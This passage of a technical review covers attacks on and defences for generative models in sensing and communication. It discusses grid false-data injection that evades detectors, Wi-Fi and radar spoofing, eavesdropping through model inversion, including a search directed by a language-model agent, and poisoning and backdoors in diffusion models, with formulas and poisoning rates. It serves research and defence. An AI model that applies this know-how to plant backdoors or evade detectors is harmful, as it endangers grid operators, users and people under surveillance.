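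The 2.1% comes from a fault in the method. The generators work with rescaled readings, and the projection was applied on that scale. Converting the result back to physical units moved it away from the consistent readings, and seven of the ten projected models fell below 30% on the 30-bus grid. The fault went unnoticed on the smaller DC grid because the alarm threshold there was looser. Razzaque and Hira then added a second projection, in physical units, and all ten models reached 100%.

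That 100% is weak evidence about the generators, because the second projection uses the full matrix H to turn any set of changes into the form Hc, so random numbers would also leave the residual unchanged. The attacker would have to know the grid's equations and be able to alter any meter. A generator could still help by making the attack look natural to a second detector. Almost none managed this on the two DC grids, but many did on the AC grid. There, the projection made attacks easier to detect, because its simplified physics left traces that the neural detector had learned to recognise.

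The study's results don't support the claim in its abstract that attackers who know less about the grid are less stealthy. The experiment measured how far the generated attacks were from the reference attacks, and that distance mostly grew as the models received more of H, by a factor of almost 38 for one flow model on the 30-bus grid.

All the data came from simulators. Razzaque and Hira also cite earlier diffusion-based attacks, including one on estimates of drone battery health, but could not compare results directly because the code was not public.

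### An attacker with a tenth of the sensors

A more realistic attacker controls only some of the meters, and the others still report correct readings. If the attacker inflates the reported demand at one bus, an uncompromised meter on a neighbouring line may show too little power flowing towards that bus to match the reported demand.

In *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN*, Islam, Kurban and colleagues (2026) studied this case on a simulated grid with 300 buses, 87 of which have sensors. The attacker controls 9, 26, 52 or all 87 of these sites and sees only their current and past readings. The attacker has no map of the network and no access to the control centre's software or detectors, but learns from past readings roughly how power and voltage vary together. A GAN then generates changes that follow these patterns and resemble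 normal operation.

On average across the four levels of access, the attack got past ten machine-learning detectors 84% of the time and a standard residual test 83% of the time. The errors in estimated demand at individual buses added up to 22% of total demand, or about 4.1 gigawatts, but the estimate of total demand hardly changed because most of the errors cancelled out. Islam and colleagues did not simulate what the operator would do next, so the effect on power generation is unknown.

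They ran seven other attacks under the same conditions. Two were older GAN methods that generate readings without using the current ones. These two distorted the picture of demand far more than the new attack did, but the learned detectors caught them almost every time. One of them passed the standard residual test 96% of the time when it could replace every reading, and never when it controlled only some of the sensors. A hand-designed attack that moved reported demand between buses while keeping the total fixed caused about half the distortion of the new attack. It failed one form of the residual test every time because it left the flow and voltage readings unchanged.

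Detectors improved when they also checked the readings against the physics of the grid. Readings scaled by a random factor got past one ordinary neural network 90% of the time, but past a version with physical checks only 5% of the time. The new attack still evaded the strongest of these physics-based detectors 74% of the time, even though the detectors' training data included examples of it.

These rates are for single hours, but a real attack might have to last longer. At the average rates, a detector would raise nearly four alarms during a day of continuous attack, compared with about one false alarm on a normal day. An operator might dismiss all the alarms if they treated each one separately, but could become suspicious if they counted them.

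### Changing the grid

Operators can also make the attacker's knowledge outdated. Devices attached to power lines can alter the lines' electrical properties, and therefore H. Suppose two identical parallel lines share a flow equally. An attacker who wants to report an extra 30 megawatts adds 15 to each reading. If the operator has changed the lines without the attacker knowing, so that they share power in a ratio of 3 to 2, changes of 18 and 12 would be consistent with the new H, so the attacker's 15 and 15 leave a residual.

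Zhang and colleagues prove that this defence can stop every attack based on the old properties only if the grid has at least twice as many lines as unknown angles. The 300-bus grid used by Islam and colleagues has 411 lines and would need 598, so the defence could never protect it completely. The operator must also alter more lines than there are unknown angles, and the altered lines must together reach every bus. If only one line connects a bus to the rest of the grid, an attacker can always falsify that bus's state. The defence also does not help in the example with three meters, because those readings have to add up whatever the properties of the lines.

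Partial protection may still be worthwhile because it leaves the attacker fewer consistent combinations to choose from, but it can raise the cost of running the grid. An attacker who learns from past readings, like the one in the 300-bus study, would presumably have to relearn after each change, though Islam and colleagues did not test this.

### Wi-Fi sensing

Radio sensing has no equation as simple as the grid's, but physics still limits what an attacker can do. Small changes to channel state information (CSI) can make a Wi-Fi sensing system's neural network give the wrong answer. An attacker who edits CSI in a file can change one frequency at one instant without changing the values around it, but a radio signal in a room normally affects neighbouring frequencies, moments and antennas together.

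In *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing*, Gopalakrishnan and Hailes (2025) measured how much difference this makes. They attacked five kinds of neural network on four public datasets, first with unrestricted changes and then with changes that had to be smooth in time and spread realistically over frequencies and antennas. The table gives average success rates for attacks on activity recognition.

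| Attack | Laboratory data, free | Laboratory data, constrained | Real-world data, free | Real-world data, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 53.5% | 27.1% | 75.4% | 19.3% |
| Transfer from a substitute model | 8.8% | 3.5% | 14.4% | 5.0% |
| One change for all inputs | 59.1% | 30.3% | 72.3% | 20.5% |

Success rates varied widely around these averages, depending on the network and the strength of the attack. White-box attacks on the laboratory data succeeded 3% of the time when the added disturbance had a ten-thousandth of the signal's power, and 65% of the time when it had about a third. The simplest network was the most robust on average in the white-box tests.

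Attacks on systems that identify people mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time, with or without the constraints. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes conclude that identification is inherently more resistant than activity recognition, but they gave the attacker a harder task for identification. An attack on activity recognition succeeded if the network gave any wrong answer, while an attack on identification had to make the network return a particular person's name.

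Training the networks on attacked examples protected identification almost completely, but it protected activity recognition much less. On the real-world data, networks trained this way recognised only 9% of activities correctly under a strong attack. A second defence, which adds random noise and takes the most common answer, raised this to 22.5%.

Neither kind of attack used a generative model. The tests added the disturbances to the receiver's channel measurements before passing them to the neural network, so none travelled through the air. Malicious software on the device could do the same, but such software might also be able to change the final result directly. The constrained figures are a better guide to what an attacker outside the device could do, though they only approximate a real channel. Attacks over the air are possible in principle. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes cite WiAdv, an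 earlier system that used radios to make a Wi-Fi sensor report false gestures.

RF-Diffusion could generate a whole CSI sequence instead of a small disturbance, but the attacker would still have to make the victim's receiver measure it in addition to the real activity in the room.

### False echoes without a generative model

An attacker can also change what the sensor measures and leave the data alone. *Analysis and Detection of RIS-based Spoofing in Integrated Sensing and Communication (ISAC)* (Shui, Chou and colleagues, 2025) simulates a roadside station that tracks a car by its radio echo and uses the result to aim its data beam. The attacker places a reconfigurable intelligent surface nearby, a panel of many small elements that can change how they reflect radio waves. The panel adds a second echo with a shifted frequency, and the station wrongly attributes the shift to the car's movement.

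In one test, the car was moving at 10 metres per second and the station's beam pointed 3.1 degrees to one side of it. The attacker could make the station estimate almost any speed from 0.1 to 60 metres per second. The station's estimate of the car's direction was off by up to 11 degrees, and badly aimed beams cut the car's data rate by up to 28%. But when the beam pointed almost directly at the car, the false echo was too weak to change the estimate. The panel also has to delay its echo to match the car's, which it can do only over a limited range of distances.

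A car that appears to jump from 10 to 60 metres per second is easy to spot as fake, so the attacker used reinforcement learning to plan a false track with believable acceleration. The attack did not use machine learning to generate the radio signals.

Shui and colleagues also built a detector that learns rules about how normal tracks develop over time, such as where a car should be during a given interval. It identified the spoofed tracks with 74.17% accuracy, compared with 20.83% for a method that looked for tracks unlike any normal group. The test used 120 normal and 120 spoofed tracks, all simulated, and covered only one type of attack.

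Even simpler objects can mislead a radar. *A Survey of Wireless Sensing Security from a Role-Based View* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes tags made of passive material that absorb or redirect the signals of car radars. The tags' designers used simulations to help choose their shapes and positions.

### What does a generator add?

In *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Hatami, Pham and colleagues (2026) use the word "deepfake" for generated sensor data, such as thermal readings and laser-scanner point clouds, as well as for faces and voices. They argue that generated data is more dangerous than replayed data because it can be new and physically consistent, and so get past standard detectors. This claim comes from a survey, and the experiments above support it only in part.

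If an attacker can replace every meter reading, a complete set of old readings will still satisfy the grid's equations, provided the grid has not changed. But readings from a cold evening may look wrong on a warm afternoon, and if the attacker controls only some of the meters, the old readings will clash with the current ones. A generator can adapt to both problems. Results from Islam and colleagues suggest that it must do so to be of much use, since the two GANs that ignored current readings did badly. Those experiments did not include replay, so they do not show how large a generator's advantage over replay would be.

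A diffusion model would have time to prepare false grid readings, because the simulated grid produced only one set an hour, but the attacker would still need a way to deliver them. That requires access to the meter or to its connection with the control centre, which the model would not provide. Even the weakest attacker in the 300-bus study had broken into nine sensor sites.

Keyed authentication tags would stop an attacker on the network from changing readings unnoticed. They do not help if the attacker controls the meter and its key, or if a reflecting panel produces a false echo. In the simulation by Shui and colleagues, the roadside station would have recorded the false echo accurately and signed the record.

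Comparing different kinds of sensor can catch some of these cases. A false radar echo could conflict with the camera image or with the car's own report of its speed. An attacker then has to fool several sensors in compatible ways, which is harder but still possible. Geng and colleagues describe specially designed objects used to attack a combined system of radar, laser scanner and camera.

Cross-checks also take time. Hatami and colleagues give the example of a protective relay in a power grid, which works in cycles of 4 milliseconds. One test for generated recordings looks for the faint hum of the mains supply and needs 15 to 20 seconds of signal. This test could help verify an operator's spoken command, but the relay would have to act thousands of cycles before the result arrived.

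## What can an eavesdropper recover with a diffusion model?

The attackers so far had to get a false signal or reading into someone else's system. An eavesdropper only has to listen, and a radio signal reaches everyone in range. Ordinary digital systems encrypt the bits before sending them. Semantic communication is harder to protect because the sender's neural network, the encoder, usually turns an image directly into signal values, leaving no bits for a standard cipher to scramble. These values represent the essentials of the image compactly, and designers train the system to work despite noise, so even an eavesdropper with poor reception may learn a lot.

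An eavesdropper who has a copy of the receiver's decoder can run it on the intercepted signal. In *Secure Semantic Communication for Image Transmission in the Presence of Eavesdroppers*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2024) simulated this with photographs of faces and a signal about three times as strong as the noise. The decoded faces scored 0.951 out of 1 for structural similarity. An eavesdropper who had only the sender's encoder could reach 0.604 through model inversion, which works backwards from the signal to reverse the encoder. This is different from running a diffusion sampler backwards.

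### Searching for the picture behind a signal

The eavesdropper starts with any image, runs it through the encoder, compares the result with the intercepted signal, and changes the image slightly to reduce the mismatch. This process is repeated many times. Recovering the original image is difficult because very different images can produce almost the same signal. In the two face experiments below, the sender transmits one complex number (two real numbers) for every twelve colour values in the image.

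A generative model narrows the search to realistic images. Let G be a generator that turns a short code s into an image. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Secure Semantic Communications in the Presence of Intelligent Eavesdroppers*, look for the code that minimises

‖r − h · E(G(s))‖² / (2σ²) + ‖s‖² / 2

Here r is the intercepted signal, E is the encoder, h is the channel's effect and σ² is the noise strength. The first term measures how badly the candidate image fits the signal. The second is the prior, which penalises codes that the generator would rarely draw and so favours typical images.

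The more noise there is, the less the estimate depends on the received signal and the more it depends on the generator. In a simplified case where the signal is a single number, r = s + noise, the best estimate is r/(1 + σ²). If the eavesdropper receives r = 2 with little noise (σ² = 0.1), the estimate is 1.82. With a lot of noise (σ² = 4), it is 0.4, close to the generator's average of 0. A picture recovered from a very noisy signal therefore comes mostly from the generator, but it can look as realistic as a correct one.

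A diffusion model can also supply the prior. At each denoising step, the attacker would adjust the estimate to match the intercepted signal more closely. Some proposed receivers for semantic communication already use diffusion models this way to repair what they receive.

### Attacks with and without the encoder

In the 2025 study, Tang and colleagues trained a semantic communication system on 28,000 photographs of faces and tested it on another 2,000. They simulated a channel with plain noise and a fading channel, in which the signal's strength and phase vary randomly. An attacker who had the encoder, knew the channel, and searched without a generator got poor pictures. When signal and noise were equally strong, the peak signal-to-noise ratio was about 15 decibels on the plain channel and 10 on the fading one, which correspond to typical pixel errors of 18% and 32% of the full brightness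 range. Yet when the signal was three times as strong as the noise, a face recognition system matched more than 80% of the pictures to the right person.

An attacker who could not see inside the encoder did better than the one using direct search. This attacker submitted images to the encoder, recorded the outputs, and trained a network to turn outputs back into images. All of the network's test reconstructions matched the right person. The network was trained on faces, so its reconstructions tended to look like faces, while the direct search could produce any pattern of pixels.

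Tang and colleagues then added a generator, SemanticStyleGAN, to both attacks. It is a GAN, not a diffusion model. It made the pictures more realistic and raised the direct search's score on the identity test to 100%. The other attack had already reached 100%, so the test could not show whether the generator made its faces more recognisable.

Their proposed defence hides the private face inside the signal for another, harmless face. A reversible network combines the two signals, and the receiver uses a copy of it to separate them. The attackers recovered the harmless face, with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of up to 27.5 decibels, and the recognition system never matched it to the private person. This also helps confirm the earlier matches, because a system that accepted any realistic face would have matched these too.

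The defence depends on keeping the reversible network secret. Tang and colleagues did not test it against an attacker who had a copy of the network, which a former user of the system might well have.

### An attack directed by an AI agent

The direct search above assumes that the attacker knows how the channel changed the signal, which a passive listener would find hard to measure. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) removed this assumption in *When Eavesdroppers Reason*. Their attacker has the encoder but knows only the channel's general statistics, so it must estimate the picture and the channel together. An error in one estimate can hide an error in the other. For example, if the received value is 6, the channel may have doubled a 3 or tripled a 2.

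A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, directs the search. After each short run it can continue, return to an earlier result, adjust only the picture or only the channel, or start again. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checks whether the picture looks like a coherent face. When a result is promising but blurred, Google's image generator Nano Banana 2 cleans it up. The generator is not given the intercepted signal and may add false features, so the system starts a new search from the cleaned face and keeps the face only if it still fits the signal.

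The simulation used a different set of faces and a fading channel with two antennas at each end. When the signal was at least three times as strong as the noise, the attack produced a face that matched the right person more than 75% of the time. When signal and noise were equally strong, it succeeded 30% to 50% of the time, while ordinary inversion almost always failed, even when the channel was known. Without the agent, the image generator produced clean faces, but often of the wrong person.

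The success rates in the two studies are hard to compare. Ordinary inversion identified over 80% of people in the 2025 study, but at the same noise level in the 2026 study it produced badly distorted faces. The studies used different channels and photographs, and the later one counted a match only when the recogniser's similarity score exceeded 0.7. The agent's advantage over other methods in the same simulation is better evidence than the 75% success rate alone.

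Neither study isolates what a diffusion model would add to an eavesdropper's abilities. The first used a GAN, and the second used a commercial image generator as an outside tool without comparing it with other kinds of generator.

### Pictures from Wi-Fi

*High-resolution efficient image generation from WiFi CSI* (Ramesh and Nishio, 2025) describes LatentCSI, a system that uses a diffusion model to turn Wi-Fi channel state information (CSI) into pictures of a room. LatentCSI builds on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a public latent diffusion model that compresses each image to about 16,000 numbers. During training, a camera photographs the room while two small computers exchange Wi-Fi signals. A network learns to predict the compressed photograph from the signal's strength at nearly 2,000 frequencies.

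After training, the system no longer needs the camera. The network predicts a compressed image from the Wi-Fi signal, and Stable Diffusion expands it into a picture. Before expanding the compressed image, Stable Diffusion can also add noise to it and then remove the noise guided by a text prompt, which changes or adds details.

Ramesh and Nishio recorded one person walking back and forth in a small room for 25 minutes, which gave them 15,000 pairs of measurements and photographs. They also used public recordings of two people making arm movements at a fixed position. For comparison, they trained a network that predicts the pixels directly. Lower values of pixel error and Fréchet inception distance are better.

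| Data | Method | Structural similarity | Pixel error | Fréchet inception distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | LatentCSI | 0.87 | 18.95 | 134 |
| Walking | Direct pixels | 0.84 | 20.45 | 268 |
| Arm movements | LatentCSI | 0.94 | 7.87 | 28 |
| Arm movements | Direct pixels | 0.97 | 7.15 | 48 |

They calculated these scores with the diffusion step switched off, so that the pictures depended only on what the network predicted from Wi-Fi. The scores therefore don't measure how accurate the pictures are after the diffusion model has altered them.

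The similarity scores may also overstate how well the method works. Most of each picture is a room that hardly changes, so a photograph of the empty room would probably score well too. In the area around the walking person, similarity fell to 0.83. The test and training photographs came from the same recording, and Ramesh and Nishio do not say how they split it. If they split it at random, nearly every test photograph was taken a tenth of a second before or after a training photograph.

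An eavesdropper would first need photographs of the room to train the network. A camera in the room already takes better pictures than the network can generate, so the clearest danger is that surveillance could continue after the camera is gone. The threat would be much greater if a network trained in one room worked in another, but these experiments did not test that.

### Is the picture faithful or only plausible?

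LatentCSI's compressed images lose faces, fine textures and writing. A prompt can fill in such details, but they come from the prompt and from Stable Diffusion's training. In the published examples, different prompts turn the same Wi-Fi measurement into different pictures. The person's position may be right while the face and clothes are invented, so an investigator who treated the whole picture as evidence could accuse the wrong person.

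Researchers could find invented details by keeping the measurement fixed and changing the random noise, the prompt or the generator. Any detail that differs between runs did not come from the measurement. A detail that stays the same may still be invented, because a model trained in one room will generate the same sofa every time. So they would also have to change the scene without retraining the model, such as by moving the sofa or bringing in a person who was not in the training data.

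Another check is to deliberately give the system the wrong measurements. If pictures made from shuffled measurements match the true photographs almost as well as pictures made from the correct ones, the score mostly reflects what all the photographs have in common.

The agent-directed attack checks its picture against the intercepted signal, which can rule out some invented details. The remaining details may still be wrong, since several pictures may fit the same signal. The identity test is stronger evidence because it checks one specific detail against a known answer, but a correct identity doesn't show that the background or clothing is correct.

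A defence can also make an attacker's reconstructed image look poor without protecting the information in it. In *Diffusion-aided Task-oriented Semantic Communications with Model Inversion Attack*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a separate classifier to recognise what attackers had reconstructed. They tested it on handwritten digits from a system with an older defence that makes reconstructions less accurate. The reconstructions had a structural similarity of only 0.175 to the originals, but the classifier still recognised 78% of the digits.

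### Adding noise on purpose

Wang and colleagues propose a defence called DiffSem for receivers that need to classify an image but not rebuild it. The sender adds noise to the features, following a diffusion model's forward process but stopping partway. The receiver uses a diffusion model to remove the noise and then classifies the result. If the channel is noisy, the sender adds less noise, so that the total noise is about the amount the receiver's model is designed to remove.

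The method relies on the fact that a label contains less information than the whole image. If H is the amount of information and C is the capacity of the channel after the added noise, the sender aims for

H(label) < C < H(image)

In theory, a signal in this range can carry the label reliably but not an exact copy of the image, though an attacker may not need one.

Wang and colleagues tested DiffSem on small photographs in ten classes. At one noise level, the receiver classified 91.7% correctly, compared with 87.3% without the diffusion model. Using the receiver's first guess to guide the denoising raised this to 93.3%. The separate classifier recognised 58.7% of the attacker's reconstructions, compared with the 10% expected from guessing, so a good deal of information still leaked.

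The attacker in this test was also fairly weak. It used an ordinary network, not a generative model, to rebuild the images, and Wang and colleagues assumed it did not know the receiver's task. An attacker who guessed the task could label some images, submit them to the sender's encoder, and train a classifier directly on the noisy features. The receiver's 87.3% without any denoising suggests that this could work well.

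A secret key would give the receiver an advantage even over an attacker with an equally good model. *Leakage-Aware Encrypted Semantic Communication with Key-Conditioned Signal Perturbation* (2026) describes such a scheme for text, in which a key controls how the sender disturbs the signal. In one version, the intended receiver scored 0.850 on BLEU, which measures the overlap between two texts and has a maximum of 1. The eavesdropper's score stayed at about 0.07 even when reception was good. Other researchers convert the features into discrete values so that they can use established public-key encryption.

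### Hiding movement from Wi-Fi sensing

Encrypting a message doesn't hide the movements of people near the transmitter. Anyone who receives a Wi-Fi device's pilot signals can measure the channel and try to recognise what people in the room are doing. In *Generative AI Based Secure Wireless Sensing for ISAC Networks*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2025) use a diffusion model to generate guard signals that disguise these movements.

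The transmitter multiplies its pilots by the guard signal. An authorised receiver has the same diffusion model, inputs and random seed, so it can generate the same guard signal and remove its effect. An eavesdropper measures the channel and the guard signal mixed together.

A perfect guard signal would cancel every change that movement causes in the signal's strength. If a moving arm doubled the strength, the transmitter would halve it. But this would require knowing in advance how somebody will move, so Wang and colleagues trained the model on combinations of the corrections for sitting down, walking, running and falling, which cover most speeds of indoor movement. The resulting guard signal cancels some of the real fluctuations and adds false ones.

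They tested the system with software radios in an office and a meeting room, one of the few experiments here that sent signals through the air. The guard signals reduced the accuracy of four activity recognisers by 70% to 82% on average. In the office, one recogniser that used only signal strength identified the five activities correctly 16% to 26% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. Another that also used phase was correct 24% to 34% of the time, because the guard signals leave the phase unchanged. Results in the meeting room were similar, although the training data came only from the office.

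An eavesdropper might get around the defence more easily than these figures suggest, because at any given moment the transmitter multiplies the pilots at every frequency by the same number. Suppose two frequencies arrive with strengths 3 and 2, and the guard signal doubles both. The eavesdropper measures 6 and 4, but the ratio is still 1.5, and changes in this ratio can reveal movement. Wang and colleagues do not report a test against an eavesdropper who compares frequencies this way. Using different guard signals at different frequencies would prevent them from simply cancelling out in the ratio.

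The protection also depends on keeping the seed secret, like a key, because anyone with the model, its inputs and the seed can remove the guard signal. The diffusion model makes the false fluctuations resemble those of human movement.

### Was a recording in the training data?

A diffusion model trained on private recordings can leak information about them. In a membership inference attack, an attacker who already has a recording tries to determine whether the model was trained on it. This could reveal that a particular person took part in a medical study or lived in a monitored home. The attack works because models often behave differently on examples they were trained on.

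Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested this in *Privacy-Preserving Wi-Fi Data Generation via Differential Privacy in Diffusion Models*, using Wi-Fi recordings of nine people making gestures. They trained RF-Diffusion on the recordings and then trained a classifier on its output. The attacker could only submit recordings to the classifier and see its answers. The table also gives results for a classifier trained on the real recordings and for two kinds of privacy protection. An attack success rate of 50% is no better than guessing.

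| Data used to train the classifier | Attack success | Similarity of generated to real data |
|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 97% | – |
| Ordinary RF-Diffusion | 84% | 0.89 |
| RF-Diffusion with hybrid protection | 72% | 0.67 |
| RF-Diffusion with full protection | 50% | 0.38 |

Replacing real recordings with generated ones gave only limited privacy. The attacker could still usually tell which real recordings were used to train the generator, even though the classifier itself was not trained on them.

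Both protections use differential privacy, which limits how much any one recording can affect the trained model. Let M be the training procedure, and let d and d′ be two datasets that differ in one recording. For every set S of possible results, differential privacy requires

Pr[M(d) is in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d′) is in S] + δ

Small values of ε and δ mean strong privacy. To achieve this, the trainer limits the influence of each example on every update and adds random noise. Full protection made the attack useless, but the data no longer helped to train gesture recognisers.

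The hybrid method first trains the model normally, then continues training with differential privacy in only some parts of the network, while a small additional network cleans up the output. The resulting data still improved gesture recognition. For a person absent from the training set, accuracy was 65.2% with real data alone, 70.1% with ordinary generated data added, and about 73% with data from the hybrid method.

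However, the hybrid method does not give the formal guarantee of differential privacy. Its first stage uses every recording without any limit or noise, and protecting later updates can't undo that. Wang and colleagues also give no value for ε. If a recording was equally likely to be in the training data or not, a guarantee of ε = 1 and δ = 0 would prevent any attacker from guessing correctly more than 73% of the time. The hybrid method's 72% is the success rate of one particular attack, and a better attack might do better.

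## How does poisoned data plant a backdoor in a diffusion model?

Anyone who can influence what a diffusion model learns can also influence what it produces. An attacker can plant a backdoor that stays hidden until the trigger appears, and how hard this is depends on what the attacker can access.

An attacker with access only to data adds altered files to a dataset, and the victim trains a model on it as usual. An attacker who controls the training can also change the forward process and the loss, but then has to get people to download the finished model. A third method is to edit some of a finished model's weights directly and share the result, which may require no training data.

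Researchers often call all of this data poisoning. *Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for BadDiffusion, an early attack that changes the training loss as well as the data. The difference matters to a defender because inspecting a dataset can't reveal a change to the loss. A company that trains its own model from scratch avoids the risk of downloading a tampered model, but it may still collect poisoned files.

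### BadDiffusion

In *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, Chou, Chen and Ho (2022) imagine a user who downloads a diffusion model, checks that its images are good and then uses it. The attacker wants the model to produce ordinary images from ordinary noise, but one particular image when the noise contains a trigger.

In ordinary training, the forward process fades a clean image into noise whose average is zero. For the poisoned examples, BadDiffusion uses a different mixture:

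x_t = √a_t · y + (1 − √a_t) · r + √(1 − a_t) · e

Here y is the target image, r is a training image with the trigger pasted onto it, and e is the usual noise. As the target fades out, r fades in, so the process ends with noise centred on r instead of zero. Without the noise, a pixel that is 1 in the target and −1 in the trigger would start at 1, pass through 0 when √a_t is one half, and end near −1. In an ordinary example, the same pixel would end near 0 whatever its starting value.

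The network also has to learn the way back. Ordinary examples keep the usual loss, and poisoned examples get another:

extra loss = average of ‖e + λ_t · r − ê(x_t, t)‖²

This trains the network to report part of r as if it were noise. The sampler subtracts whatever the network reports as noise, so every step removes a little of the trigger and leaves a little more of the target. The expression that Chou and colleagues derive for the size of that part simplifies to

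λ_t = √(1 − a_t) / (1 + √(a_t / a_(t−1)))

It is about one half when the input is almost all noise and falls towards zero as the image becomes clean.

Ordinary inputs still give ordinary outputs because the two kinds of starting noise hardly overlap. The triggers in the main tests covered 14 by 14 pixels, or 588 colour values. Suppose a trigger shifts each value by half a standard deviation of the noise. No single value looks unusual, but the combined shift is about 12 standard deviations (0.5 × √588). Random noise practically never produces a shift that large in the trigger's direction, so the network can learn the backdoor without losing its normal behaviour.

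### How much poisoned data does it take?

Chou and colleagues fine-tuned a public model on a standard set of 50,000 small photographs and varied the poisoning rate. They measured the quality of ordinary images by Fréchet inception distance, and the success of the attack by the mean squared error between the target and 10,000 images generated from noise with the trigger. The attacker wants both numbers to be low. The table shows both measures, along with structural similarity, for an attack with a grey box as the trigger and a picture of a hat as the target.

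| Poisoning rate | Fréchet inception distance, ordinary images | Error against the target | Similarity to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.83 | 0.241 | 0.00 |
| 5% | 8.53 | 0.158 | 0.31 |
| 10% | 8.81 | 0.0070 | 0.97 |
| 20% | 8.89 | 0.000012 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 10.25 | 0.000015 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 19.09 | 0.000010 | 1.00 |

The attack seems to have often failed at a poisoning rate of 5%, which the paper calls sufficient. If the model produced a perfect hat about a third of the time and an unrelated image otherwise, the average error and similarity would roughly match the reported values. Across all ten combinations of trigger and target, similarity was between 0.27 and 0.65 at 5%, and above 0.9 at 10%. A dependable backdoor therefore required about 5,000 altered images and control of the training.

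Ordinary images apparently improved at most poisoning rates, which is odd. Further training might explain this, but the control experiment doesn't settle the question because its reported results are contradictory. The paper says that fine-tuning on clean data improved on the original model, yet it gives a distance of about 28.59 after fine-tuning and 14.83 for the original. Lower distances are better, so either the claim or one of the figures must be wrong.

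The attack also worked on larger photographs of faces, with a pair of glasses as the trigger and a cat as the target. At a poisoning rate of 20%, the error fell from 0.385 to 0.003, and ordinary faces looked as good as before. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on faces in *BackdoorDM*, as part of a large comparison of attacks, and had less success. Even with half the data poisoned, the error was 0.26 and ordinary faces looked poor. They had trained for half as long and suggest that more training might help. The attack also worked for them on the small photographs, but less well at low poisoning rates. With 10% of the data poisoned, they measured an error of 0.02 and a Fréchet inception distance of 18.21, whereas Chou and colleagues had errors below 0.01 and distances of no more than 11.

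### The sampler can spoil the attack

Chou and colleagues accidentally found a simple defence, which is to clip the sampler's estimate of the clean image to the normal pixel range at each step. With a fifth of the data poisoned, clipping reduced the similarity between the output and the hat from 1.00 to 0.28 and left ordinary images unchanged.

The likely reason is in the formulas. When the noise estimate contains only half of the trigger, the other half stays in the estimate of the clean image. At the noisiest step, the calculation divides by about 0.006, which makes the leftover roughly 80 times as strong as the trigger. Clipping the pixel values removes most of this leftover, and the remaining steps no longer lead to the target. A similarity of 0.28 does not rule out some successful attacks, and Chou and colleagues expect that a more advanced attack could get around the defence.

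Faster samplers can also weaken the attack, so a user who changes the sampler for speed may unknowingly disable BadDiffusion. A deterministic sampler adds no fresh noise, so at each small step it gives the network's noise estimate only about half the weight and removes too little of the trigger. In one test by Chou and colleagues, switching to such a sampler raised the error from 0.009 to 0.128, close to the 0.148 of a model with no backdoor.

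The attacker also has to get the trigger into the starting noise, which normally comes from the user's own software. This is easier when the model starts from a picture that someone else supplies. Chou and colleagues' backdoored model repaired damaged images normally but produced the target when the damaged image contained the trigger. A related attack, DIFF2, targets diffusion models that clean up a classifier's inputs. In a radio system, the trigger might have to arrive over the air.

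### Other attacks and the access they need

TrojDiff appeared at about the same time as BadDiffusion and also requires control of the training. Truong and Le (2025), in *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, write its forward process as

x_t = √a_t · y + √(1 − a_t) · ((1 − γ) · d + γ · e)

where d is the trigger and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the final mixture is noise. The target need not be one fixed picture. According to Wang and colleagues, TrojDiff can also make the model produce varied images from a chosen class.

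VillanDiffusion extends BadDiffusion, an earlier attack by the same team, to other kinds of diffusion model, to models that take captions, and to faster samplers. Changing the sampler can still weaken the attack. Lin and colleagues prepared it for a sampler that adds fresh noise, and its error rose from 0.03 to about 0.14 when they switched to three faster samplers.

An attacker can place the trigger more conveniently in captions, because it can then be a word, a phrase or even an invisible character in the prompt. A user might copy a prompt containing the trigger from a website, or type an ordinary phrase that happens to be the trigger. RickRolling retrains only the part of the model that processes the text. BadT2I retrains the image generator to add a patch, change the style or swap one object for another whenever the trigger appears.

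Personalisation backdoors exploit a common feature that teaches a model a new object from a handful of photographs. The attacker supplies photographs of the wrong object, such as a cat for a phrase containing the word "dog". One version adds only a new word and leaves the image generator unchanged, while another retrains the generator. EvilEdit changes the weights that connect words to image content, without using photographs, so that a chosen phrase produces a different object.

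Of the attacks that Lin and colleagues compare, BiBadDiff is closest to what most people mean by poisoned data. The attacker adds a patch to some training images and gives them the wrong captions, but does not change the training procedure.

### What happened when one team compared them

Lin and colleagues tested nine attacks with the same equipment. For the attacks that replace an object, the backdoor had to make Stable Diffusion 1.5 draw a cat instead of a dog. GPT-4o, a language model that can read images, answered questions about each picture. The table shows how often the cat appeared when the prompt contained the trigger, and how much of the rest of the prompt the picture still matched.

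| Attack | Poisoned examples | Time needed | Cat appears | Rest of prompt kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RickRolling | 25,600 | 5 minutes | 96.8% | 5.5% |
| BadT2I | 500 | 3.8 hours | 40.3% | 82.2% |
| Personalisation, new word only | 6 | 39 minutes | 88.7% | 30.3% |
| Personalisation, retrained generator | 6 | 44 minutes | 51.3% | 60.2% |
| EvilEdit | 0 | 17 seconds | 61.1% | 85.3% |

RickRolling kept so little of the prompt because this version replaces all of it with "A photo of a cat". A user who asked for a dog on a beach and got a cat in a studio would probably notice. EvilEdit fails fairly often, but it is more worrying because it takes seconds, needs no data and leaves the rest of the scene alone. The success rates also depend on the method used to judge the pictures. An ordinary image classifier detected a cat in only 37.1% of EvilEdit's pictures and 24.8% of BadT2I's.

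Backdoors that add something to an image worked better than those that replace something. BadT2I put a patch in the corner of the image 99.6% of the time and turned pictures black and white 91.3% of the time. Lin and colleagues suggest that these targets work better because they don't conflict with what the prompt asks for.

BiBadDiff did much worse than BadT2I at adding a patch, with a success rate of 34.1%. This result may not reflect the strength of poisoning the data alone, because the poisoned model also did badly on ordinary prompts, getting only 19% of the details right, compared with about 85% for BadT2I. BiBadDiff trains on a small set of images with captions such as "A photo of a dog", so the model may not have learned to draw the whole scenes described in the test's everyday prompts.

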